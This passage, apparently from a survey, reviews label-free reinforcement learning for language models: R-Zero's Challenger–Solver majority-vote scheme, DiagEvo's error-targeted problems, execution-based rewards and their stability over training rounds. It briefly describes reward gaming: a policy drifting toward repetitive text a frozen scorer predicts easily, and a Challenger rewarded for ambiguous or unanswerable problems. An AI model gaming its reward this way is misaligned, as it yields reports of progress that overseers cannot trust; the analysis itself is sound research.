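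A frozen scorer always gives the same response the same score, which removes one cause of drift. The policy can still learn to write text that the scorer predicts easily, such as repeated text, which is predictable to almost any language model. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no such collapse, but they warn that the policy could drift toward the scorer's style and say they didn't test long training.

### New problems with majority-vote labels

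*Absolute Zero* has both an external reward and a supply of new problems. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also uses new problems but returns to majority voting for its reward. Two copies of a base model take turns training. The Challenger writes mathematics problems, and the Solver learns to answer them.

The Challenger's reward depends on $p$, the share of the Solver's answers that match the most common one:

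$$1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

The Challenger writes problems for the Solver, and its reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers to a problem agree. A penalty discourages similar problems. In each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 problems and the Solver answers each one ten times. The system keeps the problems on which three to seven answers agree and uses the most common answer to each as its label for that round.

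The *R-Zero* project page gives the average mathematics score after each of the first three rounds, in percent.

| Model | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |

About four fifths of the improvement came in the first round. In the third round, the 4B model's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 53.8 to 51.5, while its mathematics score was still rising.

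Mathematics scores eventually fell with more rounds at every model size that Huang, Yu and colleagues tested. A 0.6B model peaked after the first round (15 Solver steps), while the 4B model improved for three rounds before dropping sharply. Larger models lasted longer here, as they did in Wang and colleagues' runs on fixed benchmarks but not in He and colleagues' runs on DAPO.

The Challenger's reward helps explain why new problems don't prevent the decline. The Challenger earns the same reward for splitting the Solver's answers whether the problem is usefully hard, ambiguous or unanswerable. As the Solver improves, the Challenger has to find new problems that divide it, so the labels never become more certain. In *Absolute Zero*, the program's output determines the right answer, so a disputed answer doesn't become a label.

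In the short run, though, the external reward didn't produce better mathematics scores. Huang, Yu and colleagues report averages of 49.9 for R-Zero and 46.4 for Absolute Zero with the 4B model, and 53.7 and 52.7 with the 8B model. These averages come from a different version of the evaluation than the round-by-round scores. R-Zero trains directly on mathematics, which probably helps. Any advantage of execution would have to appear over longer training.

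Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, try to keep self-generated problems useful for longer. Their method, DiagEvo, uses a separate 4B model to compare a response that disagrees with the majority answer to one that agrees, and to describe where the reasoning went wrong. The Challenger then writes problems about the most frequent errors. A stricter filter keeps a problem only if the leading answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up, so a 6–4 split fails and a 6–3 split passes.

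The table shows Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on five mathematics tests. In the comparison run, the Challenger chose its topics freely but used the same stricter filter.

| Method | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of topics | 69.5 | 69.0 | 68.6 | 68.0 |
| DiagEvo | Still rising | 72.3 | 72.0 | 71.4 |

DiagEvo reached a higher peak than the other method, two rounds later. But both methods lost about a point between rounds 5 and 7, so DiagEvo delayed the decline without slowing it. Training used no labels, but Wei and colleagues used 600 labelled questions to choose the best checkpoint, and therefore when to stop.

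The DiagEvo paper also measured label accuracy against reference answers that people had verified. Without DiagEvo's error memory or its stricter filter, accuracy fell from 83 percent in round 1 to 65 percent in round 5, though some of that fall may reflect harder problems. On the same round-5 problems, models trained with the memory reached 72 percent, and adding the filter raised this to 75, so both improved the labels. But the reward still comes from a vote, and DiagEvo stops working on an error once the Solver's answers agree often enough, even if they agree on a wrong answer.

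*MM-Zero* (2026) extends self-generated training to models that read images. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct improved from 50.7 to 54.1 percent on visual mathematics in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after five. DiagEvo didn't start to decline until its sixth round, so five rounds are too few to show that this training is stable.

### The scale reached so far

The table shows how far the experiments with outside checks, and the self-checking experiment, have tested stability.

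| Source of the reward | Model sizes | Length of training | Evidence of sustained gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program execution | 3B to 14B | More than 200 steps | 7B and 14B still improving |
| The model's own check, on Countdown | 1.7B and 4B | More than 200 steps, 4,000 problems | True reward still rising after a dip in reward accuracy |
| Votes weighted by tools | 1B to 4B | 10 to 80 passes over at most 500 problems | Better final scores than TTRL, but no large-dataset test |
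| A separate model's log-probability | 0.5B to 1.5B | No long runs | Improvement over the starting model only |

The evidence is strongest for rewards based on execution, but even that evidence doesn't extend to 1,000 steps, the point at which He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote run collapsed. He and colleagues also make the broader claim that external rewards will keep improving models as data and computing power grow. So far they support it mostly with argument, and the experiment they offer uses the model as its own judge.

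He et al. cite AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, which trained on millions of problems that a program had translated into formal language. This shows that a proof checker can supply rewards for far more problems than DAPO contains. AlphaProof's results don't isolate the effect of the reward, however, because no matching run used majority votes as the reward on the same problems.

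Much of the work on agents that act over many steps still focuses on building training systems. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver to write and answer questions using a search engine, without any human-written questions. The search engine brings in information from outside the model, but finding a document doesn't establish that an answer drawn from it is right. Wei and colleagues also mention SPADE, a 2026 method for self-play in generated environments that run as programs. The program can check the outcome, but that single result may have to serve as the reward for a long series of actions.

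Training two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the programs that Absolute Zero generates would directly test whether an independent reward prevents collapse. Both copies would learn to predict the outputs of the same programs in the same order, one with Python's results as the labels and the other with majority votes. Running both for several thousand steps would separate the effect of the reward from that of the new problems, which comparing R-Zero with Absolute Zero can't do.
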